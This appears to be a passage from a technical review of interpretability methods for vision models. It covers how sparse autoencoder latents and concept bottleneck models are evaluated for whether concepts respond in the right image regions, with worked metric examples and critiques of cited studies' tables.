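If the heatmap's mean exceeds 70% of its pixels and the clicked value exceeds 94% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.40. When the response is more compact, the mean exceeds more of the pixels and random clicks score lower on average, so the scale slightly penalises compact latents.

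"Plausibility" is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives click scores multiplied by 100, first using the heatmaps that the researchers used throughout, then using heatmaps from a different method with the same clicks.

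| Model | Clicks | Clicks, second method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (class labels) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (class labels) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

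Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The supervised model, ViT-B, beats all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. But with the second heatmap method, its lead over DINOv3 in clicks shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is more secure.

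Two features of the design may favour the supervised models. The latents all come from decisions about ImageNet categories, and the supervised models were trained directly to sort images by category. Their SAEs also left about 28% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for SigLIP's, and participants never saw what was missing. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain the pattern, since ViT-S and ViT-B have almost identical reconstruction but differ by nearly six points in clicks. That shows other factors matter too, but it doesn't rule out an effect of reconstruction. The random seed matters less, since both supervised models stayed ahead when only the latents that reappeared in a second SAE were kept.

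The title's claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability rests on six models. The correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, and the correlation between plausibility and performance at outlining objects was −0.77. Neither is statistically significant, but with six models a correlation must exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. The data fit a substantial trade-off about as well as they fit no relationship.

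The tendency of a model's latents to respond in small regions was the best predictor of interpretability. It had a correlation of 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because a small region gives people something definite to point at. Models that group broad categories as people do also scored higher, though this was significant on only one of two datasets. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on clicks, but the two models differ in other ways too.

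### What labels, language models and people can each check

Labels can show that a latent follows a particular concept and, with edited pairs, that it responds when the concept changes, but they can't be used to assess latents that match no label. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these latents represent backgrounds or low-level patterns that matter to the model. Labelling errors also lower the scores of good latents. For example, the photographs that most strongly activated the coalition for "striped breast" showed stripes, but one was mislabelled. In other cases the labels revealed a real mismatch. The coalition for "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts, so it had captured the colour but not its location on the bird.

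A language model can explain any latent without a list, but in Chiaburu and colleagues' method it works only from captions. In one example, Gemma explained a latent as "green vegetation", and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. Yet in the examples Gemma had received, a patch of cloudy sky activated the latent as strongly as a leaf did. A high score therefore doesn't mean the explanation is complete. A low score is also ambiguous, because the captions, the explanation, the predictions or the latent itself may be at fault.

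Testing whether people understand a latent requires human participants, whose clicks test that understanding on a new image. Their confidence is an unreliable measure, since they were most confident about DINOv2, whose latents had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement. Their descriptions are also hard to verify, because plausibility is measured with CLIP on nine photographs that already activate the latent strongly.

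Edited images could test descriptions more strictly, whether a person or a language model wrote them. If a latent is described as "tennis ball", removing the ball from a picture should switch the latent off, and removing the racket should not. This test would be informative for a latent that Klotz and colleagues found to be the best match for COCO's "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most were all tennis scenes, but one showed no ball.

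## How is it measured whether a concept is found in the right place?

A concept score can track its concept across images and still depend on the wrong part of each image. If a score for "yellow belly" comes from the bird's head, a user who corrects the score after inspecting the belly is relying on a part of the image that the model didn't use to compute it. Researchers check for this with overlap tests, which compare where a representation responds with the region people have marked for the concept, and with removal tests, which hide the marked region and measure how far the score falls.

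An overlap test needs a map of how strongly the concept responds at each place in the image. A latent trained on patch tokens provides one directly. Many bottleneck models average over the whole image before scoring concepts, so researchers have to estimate the map with an attribution method. Grad-CAM, a common one, weights each of the network's feature maps by how strongly the concept score depends on it, then adds them up.

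### One map, several scores

Suppose a grid of 4 x 4 cells covers an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell is 56 pixels wide. The map for "beak" is zero except in the top left corner, where the top two cells have values of 0.8 and 0.6 and the two cells below them have 0.5 and 0.1. The annotators' mask covers exactly those top two cells.

Intersection over union compares two regions, so someone first has to decide which values count as a response.

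| Cells that count | Number of cells | Share of the mask covered | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Above 0.4 | 3 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Above 0.55 | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Above 0.7 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

The map is the same in every row, but its score ranges from mediocre to perfect. The lenient measure that Sinha and colleagues used on CUB, the share of the mask covered, is 100% in the first three rows.

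The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the highest value on the map lies inside the mask, as 0.8 does here, and the score is the share of images with a hit. Patrício and colleagues used this test on ViConEx-Med's maps.

CUB marks each part of a bird with a single point instead of an outline, so researchers measure the distance from the peak to that point. The percentage of correct keypoints, PCK, is

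PCK(α) = share of cases in which ‖peak − keypoint‖ / L < α

where L is a reference length, such as the width of the image. In the example, the centre of the strongest cell is 28 pixels from the left edge and 28 from the top. If the annotator's point for the beak is at the centre of the mask, 56 pixels from the left, the distance is 28 pixels, or 0.125 of the width. That is a hit at α = 0.15 and a miss at α = 0.10.

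All these measures check a concept against its own region, which Concept-SAE's localisation ratio does not.

### Threshold, grid and object size

Papers choose different thresholds. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, keep everything above half of the map's maximum, which would give 0.67 in the example. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the top 60% of the values and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. A single stray response in the opposite corner can stretch this rectangle over the whole image. Overlap scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same photographs.

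The method that produces the map matters too, as Colin and colleagues' click scores showed when they switched to another kind of heatmap.

A coarse grid limits the overlap score for small parts, while large objects lose much less at their edges. A square beak 28 pixels wide fills only a quarter of a 56-pixel cell, so choosing the right cell gives an intersection over union of 0.25. On the 7 x 7 grid of ViT-B/32, where each cell is 32 pixels wide, the best possible score is 0.77 if the beak fits inside one cell and 0.38 if it lies across the border between two.

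Size affects the pointing game differently. A random point hits an object that fills 40% of the picture 40% of the time, but it hits a beak that fills 1% only 1% of the time. PCK allows the same distance for every part, which is strict for a large belly and generous for an eye, since a peak on the beak may be close enough to count as finding the eye. Results for different parts are hard to compare without knowing what a random guess would score on each.

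### Scoring thousands of latents

A sparse dictionary adds another difficulty, because nobody has assigned its latents to parts. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore search for matches between CFM's 8,192 latents and the regions that annotators outlined. They use three measures:

- Locality takes each labelled region in each image, finds the latent with the highest intersection over union, and averages these best matches.
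- Consistency averages each latent's overlap with a label over the images where both appear, keeps the best latent for that label, and then averages over labels.
- Impurity is the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of a latent's activation that falls on each label, including the background. It is averaged over images and latents, and lower is better.

Suppose two photographs show a beak. Latent A overlaps with the beak by 0.6 in the first photograph and 0.1 in the second, and latent B by 0.2 and 0.4. Locality is computed with the best latent for each photograph, A for the first and B for the second, so it is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. Consistency is computed with the same latent for both, and A has the higher average, so it is 0.35. In the earlier 4 x 4 map, 70% of the activation falls on the beak. If the other 30% falls on the rest of the head, the impurity is 0.61 with natural logarithms.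 A latent for whole birds would also count as impure on a dataset of parts, since its activation covers heads, wings and tails.

CFM's locality was 44.3% on PartImageNet and 44.5% on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also outlines background materials such as grass. Its consistency was only 15.3% and 13.1%, and its impurity was 0.33 and 0.54. Some latent usually overlaps fairly well with a given region, but it is rarely the same latent in every picture. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that CFM beat two earlier methods with built-in maps on every measure, especially locality. The earlier methods were PatchSAE, an SAE on patch tokens, and SALF-CBM, a bottleneck model that scores a fixed list of concepts at each place in the image.

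Their own variations on CFM show why locality needs caution. The table gives results on PartImageNet for versions trained on ImageNet.

| Version of CFM | Locality (%) | Consistency (%) | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 12 active latents per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.34 |
| 6 active latents | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.36 |
| 128 active latents | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.33 |
| L1 penalty instead of Matryoshka | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
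| No smoothing of patch vectors | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.22 |

The version with an L1 penalty has better locality than the default, but almost none of its latents track the same part across images. More active latents mean more maps to choose from, which makes a good match by chance more likely. Klotz and colleagues control for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The same control would show how much of CFM's 44% comes from choosing among many maps.

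The last row shows that without smoothing, consistency falls but impurity improves, probably because smoothing spreads a latent's response over similar patches that belong to different parts.

CFM also did well at segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It rebuilds each patch's CLIP vector from the active latents and chooses the class whose text vector is closest. Its average intersection over union on eight benchmarks was 41.3%, against 41.4% for the same smoothed vectors without the SAE. The dictionary therefore keeps nearly all the spatial information this task needs. But all the active latents contribute to the choice of class, so a correct outline doesn't show that any one of them is in the right place.

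### What people saw in CFM's maps

Wittenmayer and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 908 latents from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"). For each latent, participants saw the five images that activated it most and the regions where it responded. Another 92 sets were controls that combined images and regions from randomly chosen latents. Five people were supposed to rate each set, and 152 participants remained after quality checks. They rated more than half of the latents mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were 3 or higher. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better, perhaps because specific concepts look more alike across images.

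This supports the claim that the strongest responses usually share a theme that people recognise. It is weaker evidence about location, because participants had no independently marked region to compare with and saw only the five most favourable images. The controls are also less useful than they look, because the researchers excluded anyone who had rated a random set above 3, which guaranteed low ratings for those sets.

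In a related test of CFM's hierarchy, GPT-5.5 evaluated 1,000 pairs of parent and child latents. It judged both latents consistent in 727 pairs and found a clear direction in 376 of those, which matched CFM's direction in 300. Wittenmayer and colleagues report this as 80% accuracy, which excludes the 351 pairs that had consistent latents but no clear direction.

### Hiding the region

A concept's map can highlight the right place even though the concept's score hardly depends on what is there. A removal test checks this dependence directly by scoring the concept, hiding its region and scoring it again. If the score for "striped wing" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when the wing is hidden, it depended on the wing.

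The result still needs a control, because a black rectangle or a blurred patch makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may lower the score. Hiding a random area of the same size shows how much of the drop comes from altering the image at all. A small drop can also be ambiguous, because hiding one wing may leave the other visible.

Both kinds of test have found bottleneck models using the wrong regions. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues showed examples on CUB in which concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour depended on the whole bird. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a benchmark that checks whether the peak of each concept's map is near the annotated part. Saralajew and colleagues report that most concepts in standard CBMs failed this check with each of the eight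 backbones tested.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues hid either the region relevant to a concept or an irrelevant one from a CEM and from ProbCBM, a CBM that also estimates its uncertainty. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary of the results on CUB, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points in either case. If the models had been predicting each concept from its own region, hiding that region should have lowered accuracy far more than hiding an irrelevant one.

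Jeon and colleagues tested two label-free models, LfCBM and VLG-CBM. They drew boxes around the parts in 300 photographs per dataset, or around the lesions in 100 photographs of skin disease. They then set every pixel in a concept's box to zero. On CUB, the concept scores kept an average of 87% of their value in LfCBM and 90% in VLG-CBM. On ImageNet's animal categories, they kept 94% and 99%.

These percentages make the scores look somewhat less sensitive than they are, because Jeon and colleagues calculated them after a sigmoid. LfCBM's scores on CUB kept 87% of their value and fell by 0.11, which implies an average of roughly 0.86 before the deletion and 0.75 after it. Without the sigmoid, the average falls from about 1.8 to 1.1, or 40%. But even with the region blacked out, the average score stayed above 0.5, the threshold for counting a concept as present. Jeon and colleagues don't describe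 a comparison with random boxes, and some of the fall may come from the black rectangle itself.

On CUB, the thresholded Grad-CAM region contained the annotated point for 54% of VLG-CBM's concepts, compared with 65% for LfCBM, which learns from CLIP's scores for whole images. This is surprising because VLG-CBM's training labels come from an object detector that draws a box around each concept. However, the model uses only whether the detector found the concept and ignores the box's location.

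### Why the head stands in for the belly

Saralajew and colleagues' audit of CUB gives the most detailed breakdown by part. They used the patch-limited model from their leakage experiments, in which every concept score comes from one square 33 pixels wide, so the location of the best match is known exactly without an attribution method. Training never used the part keypoints, so any agreement with them had to come from the concept labels.

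The table gives PCK at α = 0.15, about 34 pixels in their 224-pixel images.

| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All concepts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, concepts about the body and wings usually respond at the head. Suppose every photograph of one species has the label "yellow belly", including those where a branch hides the belly. A patch of belly can predict the label only when the belly is visible. The head is often visible even when the belly is hidden, and it distinguishes species well, so a patch of head can be the better predictor. The model keeps only the best match in each image, and training favours matches on the head.

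Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut. If the annotator marked "yellow belly" as absent because a branch hid it, predicting the belly from the bird's head would give the wrong answer for that photograph. The head would still be informative, because birds of the same species tend to have the same belly, which may be why the head bias shrinks but doesn't disappear.

The lower score for heads with instance-level labels is therefore not simply a loss, because a model that always responded at the head would score very well on head concepts without distinguishing any of them. Part of the gap between head and body may also arise because the beak, eyes, forehead and throat are close together, so a peak on one often counts as correct for another. But this closeness can't explain the change between the two columns, since the birds and distances are the same kind in both.

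Scores for tails and legs remain low with either kind of label. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random guess would score up to 0.07, and only the score for tails with instance-level labels is higher than that. At α = 0.50, both models score 0.95, but the allowed distance is half the width of the image, so this score shows little more than that the response is somewhere on the bird.

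Saralajew and colleagues also compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown. The peak response was closer to the concept's own part than to the other part in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with instance-level labels, where chance is 50%. Instance-level labels brought the responses closer to the right parts on average, but did little to separate parts of the same colour.

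These figures cover only concepts that the annotator marked as present with reasonable certainty, that the model also predicted, and whose keypoint was visible. They exclude false positives, where the evidence may be even further from the part, and concepts such as overall size, which have no keypoint.

The audit's removal test includes a CEM, which has no comparable map. For each concept, the researchers blurred the part it belongs to and, as controls, a random area or an unrelated part. With class-level labels, blurring the right part lowered the CEM's scores by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the right part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, even though a user watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

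The comparison has two limitations. A sigmoid score close to 1 barely changes even if the evidence behind it weakens considerably. It is also unclear how many of the 19% of changed predictions are due to losing that particular part, because the rate for random areas is not given.

The patch-limited model responded much more strongly. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 when the right part was blurred, 0.355 more than when a random area was. The drop was much larger for head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, than for concepts about other parts, whose scores fell by only 0.135 when their own part was blurred. This fits the keypoint results, though hiding the head and checking the belly scores would test the explanation more directly.

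### Training for the right place

Jeon and colleagues tried to correct label-free models without anyone marking regions by hand. Their model, LCBM, learns a prototype for each concept, a vector that represents what the concept looks like in the network's features. Training works as follows:

1. CLIP compares small crops of the image with the concept names and selects the best few for each place, seven in the version for CUB.
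2. The method compares the prototypes of the selected concepts with the network's features at that place. It averages the prototypes, giving more weight to closer matches, and uses the result to predict the class. This encourages the prototypes to match distinctive local regions, while CLIP's selection ties them to their names.
3. A localisation loss pushes each concept score to depend on the places that its prototype matches.

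The loss in the last step is

L_local = Σₖ KL(Vₖ ‖ Mₖ)

where Vₖ describes how much each place influences the score for concept k, and Mₖ how well each place matches the concept's prototype. The loss compares the two after a softmax. The full training loss adds weighted versions of L_local and the prototypes' classification loss to the ordinary classification loss.

The table compares the result with the two earlier models. All figures are percentages, and a lower value is better only in the last column.

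| Dataset | Model | Class accuracy | Point inside region | Box covered | Intersection over union | Score kept after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | LfCBM | 73.2 | 65.3 | 37.6 | 28.3 | 87.2 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 76.5 | 53.8 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 90.4 |
| CUB | LCBM | 75.2 | 72.4 | 51.2 | 29.7 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet animals | LfCBM | 83.6 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet animals | VLG-CBM | 84.2 | 54.8 | 40.5 | 23.8 | 98.7 |
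| ImageNet animals | LCBM | 83.6 | 82.4 | 70.1 | 28.6 | 88.4 |

On CUB and the ImageNet animals, LCBM's regions cover much more of the boxes than LfCBM's, but intersection over union hardly improves, so the regions must also be larger. Estimated from the averages, their area grew from about 0.7 times that of the box with LfCBM to 1.2 times with LCBM on CUB, and from about one to two times on the ImageNet animals. A larger region is more likely to contain the annotated point by chance. The gain is clearer on Stanford Cars, where intersection over union rose from 18% to 30%.

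The overlap tests also favour LCBM, because Vₖ uses the same calculation as Grad-CAM and the localisation loss therefore directly trains the kind of map these tests score. The deletion test is more independent. LCBM improves on both earlier models there, but its scores still keep 79% of their value on CUB. The prototypes usually match the right box best, but they only guide training. At test time, the concept score still comes from features averaged over the whole image.

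Accuracy is slightly lower than VLG-CBM's, by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points on the four datasets. The method also depends on CLIP, which Jeon and colleagues list as a limitation. When they reduced the crops on CUB from 56 to 32 pixels, the share of the box covered fell from 51% to 44%, because CLIP had trouble recognising parts in such small crops.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, use no prototypes. Their concept locator finds the highest value on each concept's map and multiplies the map by a mask centred there:

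m = exp(−r²/2σ²)

where r is the distance from the peak and σ sets the width of the mask. Training starts without masks. They then begin wide and shrink according to a fixed schedule, so the network gradually has to express each concept in a small area. In the 4 x 4 example, the value of 0.6 next to the peak would become 0.53 with σ = 2 cells, but only 0.08 with σ = 0.5.

This gradual change has little effect on accuracy. On CUB, the model with the locator classified 76.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet. The difference was larger on ImageNet, 73.6% compared with 76.4%, while on Places365, a collection of scenes, the model with the locator was slightly ahead.

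Wan and colleagues report that the locator finds concepts effectively, but the mask only makes a response compact around the point where the network already responds most. If the response for "yellow belly" peaks on the head, shrinking the mask will confine the concept to the head. Differences between the concepts' labels have to move the peak to the right part, which is hard when every image in a category has the same labels. The audit's patch-limited model also used only small regions, and with class-level labels it still scored most body concepts from outside the correct part.

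## Does a token's position show where its information came from?

When the patch-limited model's score for "yellow belly" peaked on the head, the evidence had to come from the head. A peak's position doesn't establish the source in an ordinary ResNet-50, whose last layers have much wider receptive fields, or in vision transformers, whose patch tokens exchange content at every layer. Heat maps from these models show where in the grid a response appears, but the cause may be in another part of the photograph.

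Heat maps also differ in what they measure. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of papers that adapt this method to transformers, distinguishes maps of the patch features that raise a score from maps of how strongly the CLS token attends to each patch. The two are easy to confuse. Some of the audited papers don't make clear whether they removed the CLS token before arranging the scores in a grid.

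### From head to wing in two layers

Suppose three tokens represent patches of a bird photograph showing the head, the neck and the wing. One number in each token records a red crown, starting at 1 for the head and 0 for the other two. In each layer, attention adds a weighted mixture of the three tokens to each of them. For simplicity, assume nothing else changes this number. The mixture added to the neck token has a weight of 0.5 on the head and 0.5 on the neck itself. The mixture added to the wing token has a weight of 0.4 on the neck, 0.6 on the wing itself and 0 on the head.

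After the first layer, the neck's number is 0.5 x 1 = 0.5, and the wing's is still 0. In the second layer, the wing receives 0.4 x 0.5 = 0.2 from the neck. The wing token now contains information about the crown's colour, although it never attended to the head. For a bird without a red crown, the wing's number would be 0, so a linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying by five. An attention map of the second layer would show the wing attending only to the neck and itself.

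In real models, information can take more routes than this. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the wing also receives a little information directly from the head. The CLS token collects information from the whole image, and patches can take it from there in the next layer.

Even an exact breakdown of a prediction by token leaves the problem in place. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, describe a medical image classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of the last layer's patch tokens instead of the CLS token. The score for a class is

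score = b + Σᵢ αᵢ (w · eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the token at position i, αᵢ its weight in the sum, w the class's own weights and b an offset. Each term is one token's exact contribution. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an influential token may contain information from other regions.

### Predicting the head from the wing

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this mixing happens within a single object. Metonymy means referring to something by the name of a thing associated with it, such as calling a monarch "the crown".

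They used an existing part-discovery method to divide each bird or face into parts, then computed a vector for each part in two ways. Late masking runs the model on the whole photograph and averages the patch tokens inside the part. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer and gives each part its own copy of the CLS token, which can attend only to that part's patches. A linear probe then predicted all the attributes from each part's vector.

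Average precision measures how well the probe ranks images with an attribute above the rest. Part specificity is the probe's average precision when it uses the matching part, minus its average precision when it uses the other parts. For example, if the probe scored 0.40 on head attributes using the head and 0.38 using the wing, the specificity would be 0.02.

| Model | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
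|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

With late masking, the wrong part predicts an attribute almost as well as the right one, even in the last four models, which Aniraj and colleagues chose because their training encourages locality. Early masking raises specificity for every model that allows the comparison. The paper reports an increase of about threefold on CUB and tenfold on CelebA, but the averages over the seven models give factors of two and seven.

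Correlations between a bird's parts could also cause low specificity. If red-headed birds tend to have red wings, the wing tokens can predict head colour even when they contain no information from the head. These correlations remain under early masking, so they can't explain the difference between the columns, but they probably explain why CUB's scores are low in both. Some of the difference could come from the readout, because late masking averages patch tokens while early masking uses a CLS token. I expect mixing between tokens to account for most of the sevenfold gap, but averaging the patch tokens in both conditions would show whether it does.

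The probe shows only that head information can be read from wing tokens, and the original model may not use it there. The head information is still a problem for concept bottleneck models built on such tokens, because they train a new predictor that can use it if it helps.

On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the region radiologists had outlined. Early masking raised this share from 53% to 62% for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. For individual findings, it rose from 40% to 90% for a collapsed lung but fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. Any overlap counts as a success, so larger parts are more likely to succeed.

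### Named parts on a transformer

Language-Anchored Decomposition, which holds maps of named concepts fixed and learns matching directions in a classifier, gave well-placed maps on convolutional networks. Akash and colleagues also applied it to the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, just before the last layer, for 500 ImageNet classes. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for a bear's "hunting stance" spread across the entire frame. The map for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile, though it is hard to say where that concept should appear. Some concepts defined by colour did better, such as "yellow peel" on a banana.

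The method scored 0.98 on insertion but only 0.02 on deletion. Akash and colleagues attribute the low deletion score to the CLS token, which they left unchanged. It already carries information from the original image, so removing concepts from the patch tokens hardly affects the prediction. They take the high insertion score as a sign that the reconstruction works, but their explanation undermines that evidence, because a prediction that hardly changes when the concepts are removed will also score well when they are added back.

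The evidence that the maps are misplaced therefore consists of visual examples from four classes. Mixing could explain the misplacement, since the same kind of concept map worked on convolutional networks, but no experiment isolates mixing as the cause.

### Concepts that respond somewhere else

Some transformers have register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no image patch and can store information about the whole image. The version of DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull* has four, alongside 256 patch tokens and the CLS token. Fel and colleagues recorded which tokens activated each of their 32,000 concepts over 1.4 million images. They found hundreds of concepts that were active only on the registers, and just one that was active only on the CLS token, which it was for every image. The register-only concepts they inspected respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion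 blur or distortion from a wide-angle lens.

An overlap score can't assess concepts that activate only on register tokens. The concept's map covers only the patch grid, so even a concept that detects motion blur perfectly would have an empty map and score zero. There is also no outline of motion blur to compare the map with.

The concepts that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" pose a different problem. For ImageNet classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active across much of the image but not on the animal. The concept disappeared when they masked the animal, so it wasn't simply detecting background.

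Suppose a rabbit fills four cells of a 4 x 4 grid and a concept responds in the other twelve. The concept's intersection over union is 0 with the rabbit and 1 with the background. A program that names concepts by overlap would label it "grass", and a reader of the map would conclude that the classifier relies on the grass, a mistake that hiding the rabbit would reveal.

Fel and colleagues first described these concepts as learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". In the conference version, they call the evidence suggestive and mention that the model may instead spread evidence for the rabbit over tokens away from it. Masking the rabbit can't distinguish these explanations, since the concept should disappear under both. Their ranking also multiplies a concept's average activation by its weight for the class, so a concept that covers most of the image can rank highly even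 with a modest weight.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a large CLIP model to estimate how common such displaced responses are. They traced each latent's activation back through the network to the image patches that contributed to it. One latent, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture and occurred only when there was also a frowning face.

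Han and colleagues compared where each latent peaked with where its information came from, for the first 100 latents in each layer. They judged mismatches by eye, a process they call subjective. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. Most latents peaked near their source, which is compatible with the metonymy results because a wing token can respond to a wing and still carry information about the head.

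### Splitting CLIP's score

Many label-free bottleneck models use CLIP's similarity between an image and a concept's name as the concept score. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the concept being visible. They compared images of the same class with and without a concept, such as birds with and without a visible tail. The average score was higher for images without the concept in 40% of comparisons on ImageNet and on MonumAI, a collection of monuments, and in 50% on CUB.

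Their remedy, CHILI, starts from the fact that CLIP's score is a sum. Each layer has several attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side, and each head passes content from every token to the CLS token. The score is therefore

S = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

where A(i, l, h) is the contribution of token i through head h in layer l, and ε collects the rest. CHILI first smooths each head's map to remove isolated peaks. These often come from patch tokens that the model uses like registers, so their position means little. It then gives each head a weight w between 0 and 1, which is higher if the head's maps tend to overlap with outlines of the concepts. A share w of the smoothed contribution goes into the object score and the remaining 1 − w into the context score.

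The table shows how well three scores separate images with a concept from images of the same class without it, measured by AUC (guessing gives 0.5). Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that looks for the attention heads responsible for such errors.

| Dataset | Full CLIP score | Locate-then-correct | CHILI's object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
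| CUB | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.533 |

The object score performs best on every dataset, but it is still close to chance, and on CUB its lead over the earlier method is negligible. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without a concept include more close-ups, which may raise their scores for other reasons. Using the object score in a bottleneck model lowered class accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

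CHILI splits each attention head's map in the same proportion at every position, so the object score still includes contributions from every part of the image. A(i, l, h) shows which token supplied the content at layer l, but by then the token at the wing may already hold information from the bird's head. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such indirect effects between layers.

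### Restricting the model or changing the image

Early masking and BagNets limit mixing by restricting what information can reach a token. The CUB audit found that small receptive fields reduce accuracy, and separating parts in a transformer can also reduce it. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each one in isolation. Switching from a single-stage model to this one lowered average precision for attributes from 72.0% to 63.5% on CelebA, but only from 34.7% to 34.2% on CUB. The two-stage model also ran at less than half the speed.

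Adding the first stage's predictions back raised accuracy above the single-stage model's on all three datasets. But the first stage sees the whole image, so the guarantee of local evidence no longer covers the combined prediction. Aniraj and colleagues nevertheless present the combination as a way to have both accuracy and that guarantee.

On the X-rays, the best version raised the share of overlapping parts from 58% to 76%. A version with equally strict isolation reached only 56%, so isolation alone doesn't explain the gain. The best version also learned larger parts that covered both lungs, which makes overlap more likely.

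A milder option is to make attention sparser. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, and reports cleaner feature maps with clearer object boundaries. Distant patches can still exchange information, so this reduces mixing but doesn't prevent it.

Restricting the receptive field makes the map reliable, but as the patch-limited model showed, it doesn't make the model use the right region.

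When researchers can't retrain a model, they can instead trace its response back to the image. SAP-ViT uses a second network to estimate what each output token contains beyond its own patch, then searches for input patches that resemble the estimate. But one of its training losses pulls the estimate towards the token's own input patch, so the resulting map may favour that patch and others that look like it, whether or not they supplied the information. Zhang and colleagues describe the mapping as approximate and don't claim that it identifies causes.

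Changing the image tests more directly which patches cause an activation. Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing the activation back restored the activation faster than patches chosen from the activation map. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so this test works best alongside one that removes patches from the full photograph.

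Neither test identifies which property of a region matters. Two latents can respond on the same patches, one to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore edit the latent and turn the result back into a picture. They change each selected patch token h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z d

where z is the latent's value, d its direction and γ the factor by which they scale it. A decoder then draws an image from the edited tokens, so a viewer can see what changes.

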